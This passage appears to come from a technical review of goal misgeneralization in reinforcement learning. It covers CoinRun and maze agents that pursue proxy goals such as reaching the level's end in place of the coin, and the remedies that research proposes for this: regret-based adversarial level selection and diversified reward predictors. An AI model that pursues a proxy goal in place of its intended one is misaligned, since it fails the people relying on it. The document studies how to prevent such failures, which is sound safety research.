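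It is less obvious whether the CoinRun agent would count as having a goal. In one of Orseau and colleagues' examples, a triangle moves along the walls of a grid. A simple reflex predicts its path far better than a goal does (20.09 against 45.55 on the same logarithmic scale), even though the triangle may seem to want to avoid walls. "Move right and jump over obstacles" might also count as a reflex, depending on how complicated a rule the tester allows a device to have. Orseau and colleagues accept that the answer depends on the observer's assumptions.

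The calculation doesn't scale to games like CoinRun. It requires a list of possible goals with sensible weights, which Langosco and colleagues say is generally hard to define. It also requires the probability that an agent pursuing each goal would produce the observed trajectory. Researchers can work out the shortest paths to every square in a small grid, but in CoinRun they would have to train an agent for each goal, which takes about 30 hours on a graphics processor. Training agents for 400 goals, one for each square of a 20 by 20 grid, would take 12,000 hours, and researchers would still have to estimate the probability of each trajectory.

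*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) proposes a related measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness. It can exclude goals that refer to the system's own actions, which prevents the trivial result that every policy has the goal of doing exactly what it does. The paper's experiments were also small.

### Looking inside the network

Before anyone reported the experiment with the moved coin, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) trained an agent on the original CoinRun game. In *Understanding RL Vision*, they describe features in one layer of its network that responded to coins, saws, enemies and walls. They also calculated how much each feature raised or lowered the critic's value estimate. The coin feature generally raised it, which could easily suggest that the agent had learned to value coins.

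In every level, the coin and a long wall appeared together at the end. Hilton and colleagues explain that this makes each object's contribution to the critic's estimate ambiguous. Suppose the estimate should rise by 2% when the end of the level comes into view. The network could add 1% for the coin and 1% for the wall, or add 3% for the coin and subtract 1% for the wall. Both give the same estimate in ordinary levels, so training does not favour either. In one episode, the estimate jumped from 95% to 98% when the network mistook a curved yellow-brown shape in the background for a coin, and that shape was next to a wall.

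Editing the network gives stronger evidence about what a feature does. When Hilton and colleagues changed the weights to remove the saw feature, the agent failed 12.76% of levels because of saws, up from 0.37%, while other failures hardly changed. When they instead made saws invisible to the original network, it failed 32.20% of levels because of saws, so the network must have had other ways to detect them. They made a similar edit for enemies moving left but not for coins, although a coin edit would have been more relevant to the agent's goal.

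Hilton and colleagues also suggest that understandable features arise only where training is varied enough, though they call this idea "highly unproven". When they trained an agent on just 100 levels, its features responded mostly to irrelevant background objects, and its critic seemed to have memorized how many steps remained. If the idea is right, a network trained with the coin always in the same place may have no feature that represents the coin separately from the end of the level.

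Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied one of Langosco and colleagues' maze agents. In training, the cheese was always in the 5 by 5 area at the top right. Mini and colleagues tested the agent on about 5,000 mazes where the path to the cheese branched off from the path to the corner, so the agent could not get the cheese by heading for the corner. It reached the cheese in 71.4% of them.

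Whether the agent went to the cheese depended partly on the maze. A statistical model that used three distances, such as the distance from the fork to the cheese, predicted the outcome with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese". The straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese still mattered after allowing for the number of steps, which suggests that the agent was more likely to pursue cheese that was close in the image. An agent like this has no single learned goal, so a test that always puts the cheese near the fork would overstate how often it pursues the cheese.

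In one layer of the network, 11 of the 128 channels tracked the position of the cheese. Mini and colleagues replaced the values in these channels with values from another maze. The agent's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affected behaviour mainly through the cheese position they encoded.

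They could also steer the agent by raising just one of the layer's 32,768 values, which often sent it to the corresponding part of the maze. This worked less well for places far from the usual route to the corner, and moving the real cheese worked better than any edit. The network probably had other mechanisms for seeking cheese that they had not found.

Two 2025 papers give further reasons to be careful with pictures of what a network attends to. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* describes agents for the video game Pong that seem, from such pictures, to track the ball but actually rely on the opponent's behaviour, which correlates with the ball's movement. *Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* applies similar methods to five kinds of CoinRun agent but uses only 10 levels, and Hilton and colleagues' network was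 already hard to interpret with 100.

A different approach is to train a policy that people can read. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) trains one in a small grid where the goal is always in the top right corner and the lava never moves. The policy is a decision tree, so a person can follow its branches and see which features determine each move. People can't do this with a network like the one in the maze study, which has 3.5 million weights.

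## Training on levels where the proxy goal fails

The most direct remedy is to train the agent with the true reward on levels where pursuing the proxy goal doesn't achieve the intended goal. Such levels can be hard to obtain, but the simplest version of this remedy doesn't require changing the training algorithm.

### Moving the coin in some training levels

Langosco and colleagues trained CoinRun agents, varying how often the coin was placed at random. When just 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin, the agents were much more likely to go for a moved coin in testing. Higher percentages helped more. If each agent had the usual 100,000 training levels, 2% is 2,000 levels.

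The incentive behind this change was small. If an agent that ignores the coin still touches it by accident in 60% of the levels where its position is random, it would miss the coin in 40% of the 2% of training episodes that use those levels, or 0.8% of all episodes. An agent that seeks the coin would therefore earn less than 1% more reward on average, yet an advantage of about this size was enough to change what the agents learned.

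Shah and colleagues varied the range of coin positions instead of the share of levels with a moved coin. They used a different training algorithm, V-MPO, and a network with memory. In each level, they chose a horizontal position for the coin and dropped it until it landed on something solid. Agents trained with the coin in the rightmost 20% of the level also went for coins anywhere else. Agents trained with the coin at the very end scored almost the same on moved coins whether or not the coins were visible, so they were probably reaching the coins by accident. The results are averages over 10 random seeds.

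In CoinRun, the training levels did not have to include every position the coin might later take. Training in the maze required more variation. Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region in the upper right corner and varied the size of the region from 1 to 16. The agents got better at finding cheese elsewhere as the region grew, but they continued to use location as a proxy until the region was quite large.

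A likely reason is that heading for the corner was still a good way to start. If the cheese is always near the corner, an agent can go there first and then look for the cheese. Such levels penalize going to the exact corner but not going to the area around it. A CoinRun agent has to travel through most of the level anyway, which may be why a narrow range of positions was enough.

A designer who knows the proxy can vary the right feature, but Shah and colleagues consider anticipating every relevant kind of variety a core difficulty. Features that never change during training are easy to overlook. For example, moving the coin does not teach the agent what to do if the coin changes colour. Abdel Sadek and colleagues study a more tractable case, in which levels that distinguish the proxy from the intended goal appear only rarely in training and the designer does not know which ones they are.

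### Why rare levels may not be enough

Abdel Sadek and colleagues define a proxy-distinguishing distribution shift as one in which the share of distinguishing levels rises from α in training to β in deployment. The worrying case is when α is close to 0 and β is close to 1. In the original experiment with the moved coin, α was 0.

Ordinary reinforcement learning aims for the highest average return over the training levels, an objective known as maximum expected value. In practice, training stops somewhat short of the best policy, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that it may produce any policy whose average return is within a small ε of the highest possible.

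Their first theorem applies when returns lie between 0 and 1. If α is at most ε, at least one of the policies that training may produce is a best policy for the proxy goal R' in deployment. The proof constructs such a policy:

1. Take a policy that is best for R' in every level. In the distinguishing levels, choose one that does badly on R.
2. In the other levels, this policy is also best for R, so it loses nothing there.
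3. In the distinguishing levels, it loses at most 1, since returns lie between 0 and 1.
4. Its average loss in training is therefore at most α, which is no more than ε.

The theorem also gives a minimum size for the failure. If, in each distinguishing level, some best policy for R' has an intended return more than C below the maximum, then the constructed policy's intended return in deployment is, on average, more than βC below the maximum.

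For example, let α be 0.01, and suppose that the best policy earns 0.9 in every level. A policy that pursues the proxy goal earns 0.9 in the ordinary levels and 0 in the distinguishing ones, so its average return in training is

0.99 × 0.9 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.891

This policy's average return is only 0.009 below the best, so training that gets within 0.01 of the best may end with this policy. If every level in deployment is distinguishing, the policy's return there is 0.

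The theorem shows that this outcome is possible, not that it is likely. It leaves out inductive biases, which may favour the intended goal. CoinRun with the coin placed randomly in 2% of levels shows that a small average advantage can be enough to steer training towards that goal.

Raising the share of distinguishing levels, α, limits a policy's average shortfall on those levels but does not eliminate it. If a policy's average return is within ε of the best possible, its average shortfall on the distinguishing training levels is at most ε/α. With ε at 0.01, raising α from 0.01 to 0.1 lowers this limit from 1, which rules nothing out if returns range from 0 to 1, to 0.1. Dividing ε by ten would have the same effect, but a designer generally cannot measure ε, because that requires knowing the best possible average return.

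### Minimizing the worst regret

Regret is the best possible return in a level minus the return of the agent's policy. In the example, the policy that pursues the proxy goal has a regret of 0 in ordinary levels and 0.9 in distinguishing ones. Its average regret in training is 0.009 because only 1% of the training levels are distinguishing.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose a different objective, minimax expected regret, which looks for the policy whose worst regret is as low as possible:

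minimize over policies π the maximum over mixes of levels Λ of regret(π, Λ)

This amounts to a game between the agent and an adversary. The adversary, a part of the training program, chooses levels where the agent's regret is high, and the agent trains on them. If the agent ignores the coin, the adversary can choose levels where the coin is out of the way, until ignoring it no longer earns a high reward.

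The second theorem concerns policies that come within ε of the lowest possible worst-case regret. Any such policy also comes within ε of the best return on every mix of levels drawn from the given space, for these reasons:

1. The policy's regret in deployment cannot be higher than its regret on the worst mix of levels.
2. The lowest possible worst-case regret is 0, because an agent that can see the whole level could, in principle, play every level perfectly.
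3. A policy within ε of this optimum therefore has a regret of at most ε on the worst mix, and so at most ε in deployment.

This argument does not use the share α. When ε is 0.01, the policy that pursues the proxy goal is ruled out because its worst-case regret is 0.9.

The guarantee follows almost directly from the objective. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove the converse, that a policy within ε of the best on every mix must be within ε of the minimax-regret optimum. Finding such a policy is the hard part. An ε of 0.01 is a much stricter target here than in the first theorem, because it must hold in every level, not just on average. If the adversary only gets within η of the highest regret, the guarantee weakens to ε + η.

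The guarantee also weakens if the agent cannot see the whole level. For example, two levels might look identical, each with a left and a right door, but have the coin behind different doors. Opening the wrong door ends the episode. If getting the coin is worth 0.9, an agent that picks a door at random has a regret of 0.45 in both levels, and no policy has a lower worst-case regret. An agent with a regret of 0.4 in all other levels would therefore still be optimal by this objective, even if it could easily do better there. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest refining the objective so that it also compares policies whose worst-case regret is equal. This matters for CoinRun, where the end of the level is often out of view.

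A simpler adversary would select levels where the agent's return is low, without comparing it with the best possible return. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried this in mazes where a mouse looks for cheese. For most training mixes, about 80% of the levels the adversary chose were impossible to solve because walls cut the mouse off from the cheese, compared with about 18% of the ordinary training levels. The agents learned little from these levels and did badly even in ordinary ones. An adversary that selects for regret would not favor impossible levels, because the best possible return there is also 0, so the regret is zero.

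### Three ways to choose levels

Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared ordinary training with two existing methods that approximate minimax regret. All three use PPO to update the policy but train it on different levels.

Ordinary training uses domain randomization. In each cycle, the program generates new levels from a fixed mix, the agent plays them, and PPO trains the agent on the results. The mix doesn't change, so a rare kind of level stays equally rare throughout training.

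Robust prioritized level replay, or PLR, also keeps a store of up to 4,096 levels. It alternates between two kinds of cycle:

1. In about two thirds of the cycles, the program generates new levels and the agent plays them without training. The program estimates the agent's regret in each level and stores the levels with the highest estimates.
2. In the remaining cycles, the program draws levels from the store, favouring those with high estimates. The agent plays them, PPO trains on the results, and the program updates the estimates.

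The generator may produce a distinguishing level only once, but the agent can train on it many times. As the agent improves on that level, the level's regret falls and other levels replace it.

ACCEL ("adversarially compounding complexity by editing levels") adds a third step. After each training cycle, it makes altered copies of the levels the agent has just trained on. In these experiments, each copy received 12 random edits, such as adding or removing a wall or moving the mouse's starting position. The agent plays the copies, and the program stores those with high estimated regret, so a single distinguishing level can lead to many others.

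In the main experiments, the edits did not change the features that separated the two goals, such as the position of the cheese. ACCEL could make more distinguishing levels from those it had found, but it could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one.

Both methods need an estimate of regret, which depends on the best possible return in a level. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried two estimators:

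- Max-latest takes the highest return the agent has ever achieved in the level and subtracts its current average return there. It works in any game where the program can replay a level.
- Oracle-latest replaces the highest return so far with the true maximum, which an algorithm calculates by solving the level.

In a maze where the shortest path to the cheese takes d steps, the true maximum return is γ^(d−1), or about 0.98 when γ is 0.999 and the path is 20 steps. An agent that always misses the cheese in such a maze therefore has an oracle-latest estimate of 0.98. If it has never reached the cheese there, its max-latest estimate is 0 − 0 = 0, the same as if it had mastered the level. A single lucky success is enough to raise the max-latest estimate to nearly 0.98.

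The true maximum is harder to calculate when the agent has to collect keys and open chests. Abdel Sadek and colleagues' algorithm checks 21,600 possible orders for doing so in each level. They included this estimator to show what better regret estimates might achieve, since a designer would rarely have an exact solver for a complex task.

### Results in three small games

The experiments used mazes on a 13 by 13 grid, modelled on the maze and keys-and-chests games of Langosco and colleagues. The agent could see the whole maze, and an episode lasted at most 128 steps. Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison, and then tested the agents on distinguishing levels.

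| Game | Ordinary levels | Distinguishing levels | Share that ordinary training needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Cheese in the top left corner | Cheese anywhere | About 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Cheese and dish in the same place | Cheese and dish in separate places | About 1% |
| Keys and chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | About 10% |

Below these shares, agents with ordinary training tended to pursue the proxy goal. They went to the empty corner or the dish, or collected more keys than they could use, but they still did well in ordinary levels.

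The regret methods usually needed fewer distinguishing levels. In the corner game, PLR and ACCEL both generalized well with a 1% share of these levels, whichever estimator they used, and some combinations did so at lower shares. ACCEL with the oracle-latest estimator was the most robust, generalizing well in all three games at every share above zero, down to 0.001%. PLR with the max-latest estimator was generally the least robust.

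In the two cheese games, PPO trained on 200 million steps, in cycles of 32,768 steps spread over 256 copies of the game. If each copy received its own level each cycle, ACCEL generated about 1.6 million new levels. At a share of 0.001%, only about 16 of these were distinguishing, and ACCEL had to find and multiply them. At a share of 1%, ordinary training would have included more than 15,000 distinguishing levels, but the agents in the corner game still learned the wrong goal. Each update averages over many levels, so the few distinguishing ones had little influence.

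The regret methods worked by changing this balance. They selected distinguishing levels more often than the generator produced them, with one exception in keys and chests. As the generator produced a smaller share of these levels, the selected share also fell, and most of the methods eventually failed.

Some agents that did well on average over random cheese positions still failed when the cheese was in particular places. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested agents in a single maze with the cheese in each of 122 positions. More advanced methods and higher shares of distinguishing levels made the agents succeed in more of these positions, but some agents still failed in a few.

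The comparison used the same number of training steps for each method, but the regret methods required additional play to estimate regret. This increased the time for a run on a graphics processor from 40 minutes to about 80 in the cheese games, and from 60 minutes to 110 in keys and chests.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also ran ordinary training for longer to see whether it would catch up. In the dish game, with a share of 0.1%, it gradually stopped producing the wrong goal after 200 million steps. This fits the first theorem, since longer training should reduce ε. The extra training helped less as the share fell. Even after 1.5 billion steps, ordinary training did not match what most of the regret methods had achieved after 200 million.

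### How far the thresholds carry over

In the dish game, the required share can depend heavily on details of the agent's input. The input consists of several grids, each marking the position of one kind of object. To make the dish easier to learn than the cheese, Abdel Sadek and colleagues repeated the dish's grid six times and included the cheese's only once. With only one copy of the dish's grid, even ordinary training was fairly robust at small shares. Extra copies made ordinary training much worse but had little effect on the regret methods.

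The figures of 1% and 10% are therefore not general rules, and neither is the 2% from CoinRun. Abdel Sadek and colleagues describe 2% as preventing goal misgeneralization, while Langosco and colleagues claim only that it "greatly improved" generalization. Langosco and colleagues did not report shares between 0 and 2%, so the lowest share that would have worked is unknown. A designer cannot tell in advance how many distinguishing levels will be enough without knowing how strongly the network is biased towards the proxy.

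The kind of distinguishing level also matters. In another version of the corner game, Abdel Sadek and colleagues restricted the cheese in the distinguishing levels to a square region around the corner, then tested the agents with cheese placed anywhere. Agents from ordinary training did badly whatever the size of the region. The regret methods selected more of the restricted levels and, in some cases, produced agents that found cheese outside the region.

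Abdel Sadek and colleagues did not test the regret methods on CoinRun. PLR would be fairly easy to apply, because it needs only a level generator and a way to replay levels. Calculating exact regret would be harder, because a shortest path through a grid does not account for jumps and moving enemies. A designer would probably have to use an estimate like max-latest instead.

### No distinguishing levels to find

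If training includes no distinguishing levels, PLR has none to select. ACCEL had the same problem in the main experiments because its edits could not create such levels. Both methods failed when the share of distinguishing levels was 0%.

ACCEL succeeded with a 0% share of distinguishing levels when Abdel Sadek and colleagues allowed different edits. Eleven of the 12 edits were of the usual kind. The last moved the cheese to a random position in the corner game, moved both the cheese and the dish in the dish game, or reset the numbers of keys and chests. ACCEL then filled its store with distinguishing levels using either regret estimator.

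This success depends on edits that separate the intended goal from the proxy, so the editor must be able to change whatever accompanies the reward. Moving the cheese can reveal that the agent is heading for the corner, but only if the editor is allowed to move it. In CoinRun, adding and removing crates would not help if the coin always stayed at the right-hand end.

One variant of ACCEL could create new distinguishing levels, but it did worse than the original, which could not create them but preserved those it found. The variant's last edit made the level distinguishing with probability α and ordinary otherwise, so when α was small, it turned nearly every copy of an existing distinguishing level back into an ordinary one.

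The second theorem covers only the given space of levels, so it offers no protection if no accessible level is distinguishing and no edit can produce one that is.

### Wrong regret estimates

In keys and chests, ACCEL with the max-latest estimator did worse than ordinary training. The estimates were apparently the problem, since ACCEL did well in the same game with the oracle-latest estimator.

For example, in a hypothetical level with three chests, the best route opens them at steps 15, 25 and 40. With γ at 0.999, the return is about 2.92. The agent collects all ten keys first and opens the chests at steps 60, 80 and 100, for a return of about 2.77, so its true regret is about 0.15. If the agent always plays the level this way, its highest return equals its average, and the max-latest estimate of regret is 0.

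The max-latest estimator is more likely to favour levels in which the agent's results vary, because one good episode raises the highest return above the average. These may not be the levels in which the agent pursues the wrong goal. Chests are scarce in the distinguishing levels, so the agent is unlikely to achieve a high return there by chance, and max-latest is prone to underestimate regret in those levels.

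Editing levels can make the error worse. PLR may select the wrong levels, but ACCEL also makes edited copies of them, which can displace more useful levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that this is why max-latest hurt ACCEL more than PLR. As possible improvements, they propose training a second policy to estimate the best return or using a critic's predictions. Using a critic also carries a risk, since the CoinRun critic that Langosco and colleagues studied valued the end wall instead of the coin.

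Abdel Sadek and colleagues expect the approach to work better as AI systems become more capable, because a more capable adversary should be better at finding or creating rare, high-regret levels. Their results support this only in part. The adversaries they tested used stored levels and random edits, not a capable model, and the more flexible adversary did worse in keys and chests when its regret estimates were poor.

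Adversarial training could also amplify errors in the reward function, because the adversary looks for levels where the agent earns less reward than it could. Suppose a bug in a few CoinRun levels gives reward for touching a saw. An agent that correctly avoids saws would appear to have high regret there, so the adversary would select those levels more often and train the agent to touch saws. Under ordinary training, the same bug might have almost no effect because those levels would be so rare.

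## Deriving several candidate goals from the same data

Training on distinguishing levels works only if the designer can supply the true reward there. A designer may instead have unlabelled levels, where the coin lies in other places but the agent receives no reward. The designer can train several reward predictors, each representing a candidate goal, to fit all the labelled data but make different predictions on the unlabelled levels. The designer then selects one.

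### When a concept's features come apart

Stuart Armstrong, one of ACE's developers, described the underlying problem in a 2020 post on "model splintering", which he and his colleagues cite in their CoinRun paper. Franklin and colleagues trace the problem to human concepts, claiming that every concept outside mathematics refers to a collection of features that usually occur together. When those features stop occurring together, a reward function that relied on the concept no longer has one clear meaning, which they call value splintering.

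In one of their examples, a classifier learns from pictures of wolves on snow and foxes on grass. It can get every picture right by telling white from green, and the labels don't determine what it should call a wolf on grass. They also mention a real classifier that seemed to detect pneumothorax (collapsed lung) but had learned to detect chest drains, the tubes used to treat it, so it was no use for finding untreated patients.

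*Reward splintering for AI design* suggests extending a splintered definition by looking for consistency, simplicity and analogies with other values. If several extensions remain plausible, it recommends a conservative mix of them.

Franklin and colleagues describe the aim but give no algorithm for achieving it. The published algorithms mostly come from image classification, where a network predicts a label for each image. In a game like CoinRun, a network could label each frame of play "reward" or "no reward". Armstrong and colleagues believe ACE was the first use of this approach in reinforcement learning.

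### Four goals from two features

Suppose a frame of CoinRun has only two features, whether the character is at the right-hand end and whether it is touching the coin. The labelled levels contain two of the four combinations. Four reward functions fit them:

| At the right end | Touching the coin | Label | "End" | "Coin" | "Both" | "Either" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No reward | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
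| Yes | Yes | Reward | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Yes | No | None | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| No | Yes | None | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Ordinary training produces one of these, and training many networks with different random seeds tends to produce the same one. Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues showed this in *Evading the Simplicity Bias* (2021), using collages of four small pictures: a handwritten digit, a house number, an item of clothing and an object such as a car. In training, each picture alone was enough to predict the label. They trained 32 networks with different seeds, and all relied on the digit. The best of the 32 scored 99.7% when only the digit was informative, but about 50%, or chance, when only one of the other pictures was.

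### Penalizing aligned gradients

Teney and colleagues' remedy is to train the predictors together and penalize them for relying on the same features. They measure this with input gradients. A predictor's input gradient lists how much its output would change if each input feature changed slightly. For two predictors g₁ and g₂, the similarity at a training example h is the dot product

δ(h) = ∇g₁(h) · ∇g₂(h)

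In the two-feature example, a predictor that follows only the right-hand end has a gradient of (1, 0), and one that follows only the coin has (0, 1). Their similarity is 0. Two predictors that both follow the end have a similarity of 1. The full training objective is

total loss = sum of the predictors' errors on the labels + λ × sum of δ over all pairs of predictors and all training examples

The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. In practice, the predictors are small networks that start from different random weights and take their input from one shared image-processing network. The gradients are with respect to the shared network's features, not the raw pixels.

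This method needs no unlabelled images during training. Close to a training example, a predictor's output is roughly its output at the example plus the gradient times the distance from the example. The predictors have learned the same labels, so their outputs agree at the example, but their gradients differ. Their outputs therefore diverge on images unlike the training data. After training, someone uses extra information to select a predictor.

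When 32 networks were trained on the collages with the penalty, each of the four pictures was used by at least some of them. The best network for each picture scored 95.6% on digits, 81.8% on house numbers, 69.2% on clothing and 61.1% on objects. Networks trained on collages in which only the relevant picture was informative scored 99.7%, 89.7%, 77.4% and 68.7%, respectively, so some of the errors on objects occur because objects are hard to recognize in such small pictures.

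The method may not work as well on larger images. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) reimplemented it on collages twice as wide and twice as tall, and 16 networks again learned only the digit.

### DivDis

Lee and colleagues' own method, DivDis, compares predictions instead of gradients and uses unlabelled data. It trains one network with several output layers, called heads, each of which makes its own prediction. The heads share all the earlier layers. Each training step works as follows:

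1. The program draws a batch of labelled images and a batch of unlabelled ones.
2. On the labelled batch, it computes each head's cross-entropy loss, a standard measure of how far the predictions are from the labels.
3. On the unlabelled batch, it averages each head's predicted probabilities. For each pair of heads, it also averages the product of their probabilities, which gives a table of how often each combination of predictions occurs.
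4. From these averages, it computes the mutual information of each pair, a measure of how much one head's prediction reveals about the other's.
5. It compares each head's average prediction with the proportions of labels the designer expects, usually those in the labelled data. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two match.
6. It updates the shared layers and the heads to reduce the weighted sum

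total loss = Σ label loss + λ₁ × Σ mutual information + λ₂ × Σ balance penalty

The first and last sums run over the heads and the middle one over pairs of heads. Lee and colleagues usually used two heads. They set both λ₁ and λ₂ to 10 in their simpler tests but used a λ₁ as high as 1,000 in a language task. Each training step takes about twice the time and memory of an ordinary one, because the network processes two batches.

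To select a head, a person labels the few unlabelled images on which the heads disagree most, and the program keeps the head with the most correct predictions. Lee and colleagues generally used 16 labels, though in one test a single label was enough.

### Mutual information in the two-feature example

For two heads with predictions a and b, the mutual information is

I = Σ p(a, b) × ln [p(a, b) / (p(a) × p(b))]

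where the sum covers every combination of predictions. Suppose the unlabelled frames contain the four combinations of features equally often.

If both heads predict reward at the right-hand end, they always agree. Each predicts reward in half the frames, so p(1, 1) and p(0, 0) are both 1/2, and the other two combinations never occur. This gives

I = 2 × ½ × ln [½ / (½ × ½)] = ln 2 ≈ 0.693

If one head follows the end and the other follows the coin, each of the four combinations of predictions occurs in a quarter of the frames:

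I = 4 × ¼ × ln [¼ / (½ × ½)] = ln 1 = 0

The remaining pairs fall in between. "Both" and "either" have a mutual information of about 0.085, and pairing "end" or "coin" with one of them gives about 0.216. The loss is therefore lowest when one head learns "end" and the other learns "coin".

Two heads that always made opposite predictions would also have a mutual information of ln 2. Lee and colleagues chose the measure partly for this reason, since a head that reverses another's predictions relies on the same feature.

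The balance penalty discourages heads that predict "no reward" for every unlabelled frame. Such a head has a mutual information of 0 with any other head, and it can still fit the labelled data if the labelled and unlabelled frames differ recognizably. When the designer expects reward in half the frames, the penalty for this head is ln 2.

Real CoinRun footage is far less balanced, because the character spends most of its time away from the coin and the end of the level. If two identical heads each predict reward in 1% of frames, their mutual information is only about 0.056. The designer would probably have to increase λ₁ or select unlabelled frames that show coins and end walls more often.

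### D-BAT

Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, proposed a similar method, D-BAT, at about the same time. It trains separate networks one after another, because they found that training them simultaneously was unstable. The first network trains on the labelled data in the ordinary way. The second trains on the same labels, with an added penalty for agreeing with the first on unlabelled data:

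agreement penalty = −ln [p₁(1 − p₂) + (1 − p₁)p₂]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of reward that the two networks predict for an unlabelled frame. If both are 0.9, the penalty is about 1.71. If the second network predicts 0.1 instead, the penalty falls to about 0.20.

Pagliardini and colleagues prove that this works in a setting almost identical to the two-feature example. They assume that the features match in all the labelled data, that the first network has learned one of them, and that the unlabelled data contain only cases where the features differ. The best second network then uses the other feature. In CoinRun, if the first network predicted reward at the right-hand end, the second would predict it at the coin.

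### Results when the correlation is complete

Several tests are difficult in the same way as the original CoinRun levels, because the spurious feature predicts every label in the training data. Lee and colleagues created such tests by removing all the exceptions from standard datasets. They report worst-group accuracy, which is the network's lowest accuracy on any combination of label and spurious feature. Pagliardini and colleagues report overall accuracy on test images in which the spurious feature is random.

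| Method | What the network should recognize | Spurious feature | Ordinary training | With the method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DivDis | Water bird or land bird | Background | 7.0% | 82.4% |
| DivDis | Slightly open mouth | Lipstick | 57.0% | 85.6% |
| DivDis | Whether one sentence follows from or contradicts another | Negation words | 22.8% | 71.5% |
| D-BAT | Shape of a digit | Its colour | 12.3% | 90.2% |
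| D-BAT | Coat or dress | Digit beside it | 52.9% | 94.8% |
| D-BAT | Car or truck | Digit beside it | 50.0% | 73.3% |

These gains are large, but ordinary training had no access to the unlabelled images or to the labels used to select a head. Lee and colleagues also trained two independent networks on the bird images and selected one using the same procedure as for DivDis. The selected network's worst-group accuracy was only 36.0%, so most of DivDis's advantage came from making the heads disagree, not from the extra labels. With four of those labels, DivDis did better than two methods that used 128 labelled images for further training.

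The gains were smaller for a correlation that arose naturally. Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on chest X-rays and measured the area under the curve, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking of patients. For patients with pneumothorax but no drain, the score rose from 0.717 to 0.737. For those with a drain, it fell slightly, from 0.904 to 0.902. The researchers had to know about the proxy when they prepared the data, because they selected the unlabelled X-rays so that half showed a drain.

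Both methods also did well at detecting tumours in tissue images from a hospital that was not in the labelled data. DivDis reached 90.4% accuracy, compared with 86.7% for the best of five other methods that used unlabelled images. D-BAT reached 93.1%, compared with 80.3% for ordinary training.

When Aligned AI announced ACE, it described a test with pictures of faces. In the labelled images, the smiling faces had a red bar under them and the frowning ones had a blue bar, so the labels fit both a rule based on expression and a rule based on bar colour. The company said ACE separated the two rules, although bar colour is much easier for a network to learn than expression. The announcement gave no accuracy figure for this test and the algorithm is proprietary, so the test is much weaker evidence than the published benchmarks.

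### Unlabelled data that keep the correlation

If the coin is also at the right-hand end in the unlabelled levels, the predictors for "coin" and "end" give identical outputs there. Training the heads to disagree on those levels can't separate the two goals and may make the heads differ in some irrelevant way.

*Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (Benoit, Jiang et al., 2023) measured how much the composition of the unlabelled data matters. It defines the spurious ratio r as the share of examples in which the spurious rule gives the correct answer. At r = 1 the rule is always right, at r = 0.5 it is no better than guessing between two labels, and at r = 0 it is always wrong.

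For two balanced features, the mutual information between the correct rule and the spurious one is

I = ln 2 + r ln r + (1 − r) ln (1 − r)

with 0 × ln 0 counted as 0. This is 0 at r = 0.5, about 0.131 at r = 0.75, and ln 2 at both r = 1 and r = 0. DivDis therefore penalizes the pair we want, "coin" and "end", as heavily when the two rules always disagree as when they always agree. D-BAT has the opposite preference and works best when they always disagree.

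Experiments with the car-and-truck images confirmed this. D-BAT did best at r = 0 and DivDis at r = 0.5. Each method lost up to 30 percentage points of accuracy away from its best ratio, and changing the number of predictors or the weight of the disagreement penalty did not make up the loss. Both fell to chance as r approached 1.

A designer with unlabelled CoinRun levels usually won't know the ratio, because calculating it requires the true labels. The ratio depends on which frames the program collects. An agent that runs right will often reach the end but touch a moved coin only by accident, so its frames may contain many examples of one mismatch and few of the other. Benoit and colleagues suggest estimating the ratio and mixing the two disagreement penalties to match, or collecting data with a particular ratio.

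The content of the unlabelled images also matters. When Pagliardini and colleagues repeated the car-and-truck test with unlabelled images that showed other things, such as frogs and cats, beside the digits, accuracy fell from 73.3% to 58.0%. A similar change in the coat-and-dress test reduced accuracy from 94.8% to 89.0%.

*Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) examines a related use of unlabelled data, in which a weaker network (the teacher) labels images and a stronger one (the student) trains on those labels. As the unlabelled data included more exceptions to the spurious correlation, the student's improvement over the teacher grew if the teacher had learned from data without the correlation, but shrank if the teacher had learned the correlation. This suggests that varied CoinRun levels would help less if a predictor that had already learned "reach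 the end" supplied the missing rewards.

### More proxies than heads

Two heads can cover "coin" and "end", but a game may have more than two candidate goals. Suppose a third feature, such as a change in the background, also accompanies every reward in training and varies independently of the other two in the unlabelled levels. Two heads that follow the background and the end have a mutual information of 0, the same as a pair that includes the coin. The loss therefore does not favour the pair with the coin, and if neither head learns the coin, selecting between the heads cannot recover it.

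Lee and colleagues saw this problem in the collages, which each had four predictive pictures. Increasing the number of heads from two to four raised DivDis's best accuracy from 66.5% to 75.1% on house numbers, but only from 51.5% to 53.4% on objects. Even having one head per feature did not ensure that some head would learn the hardest feature.

Adding heads did not help in Benoit and colleagues' tests. On the birds with complete correlation, D-BAT's worst-group accuracy was 57.1% with two, three, four or five networks. DivDis stayed between 48.4% and 51.7%, and accuracy fell when they tried many more heads, such as 64. These results are compatible with those on the collages, because extra heads help only if training leads them to useful features. The collages had four such features to find, while the birds came with one known spurious feature.

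### Disagreement over meaningless features

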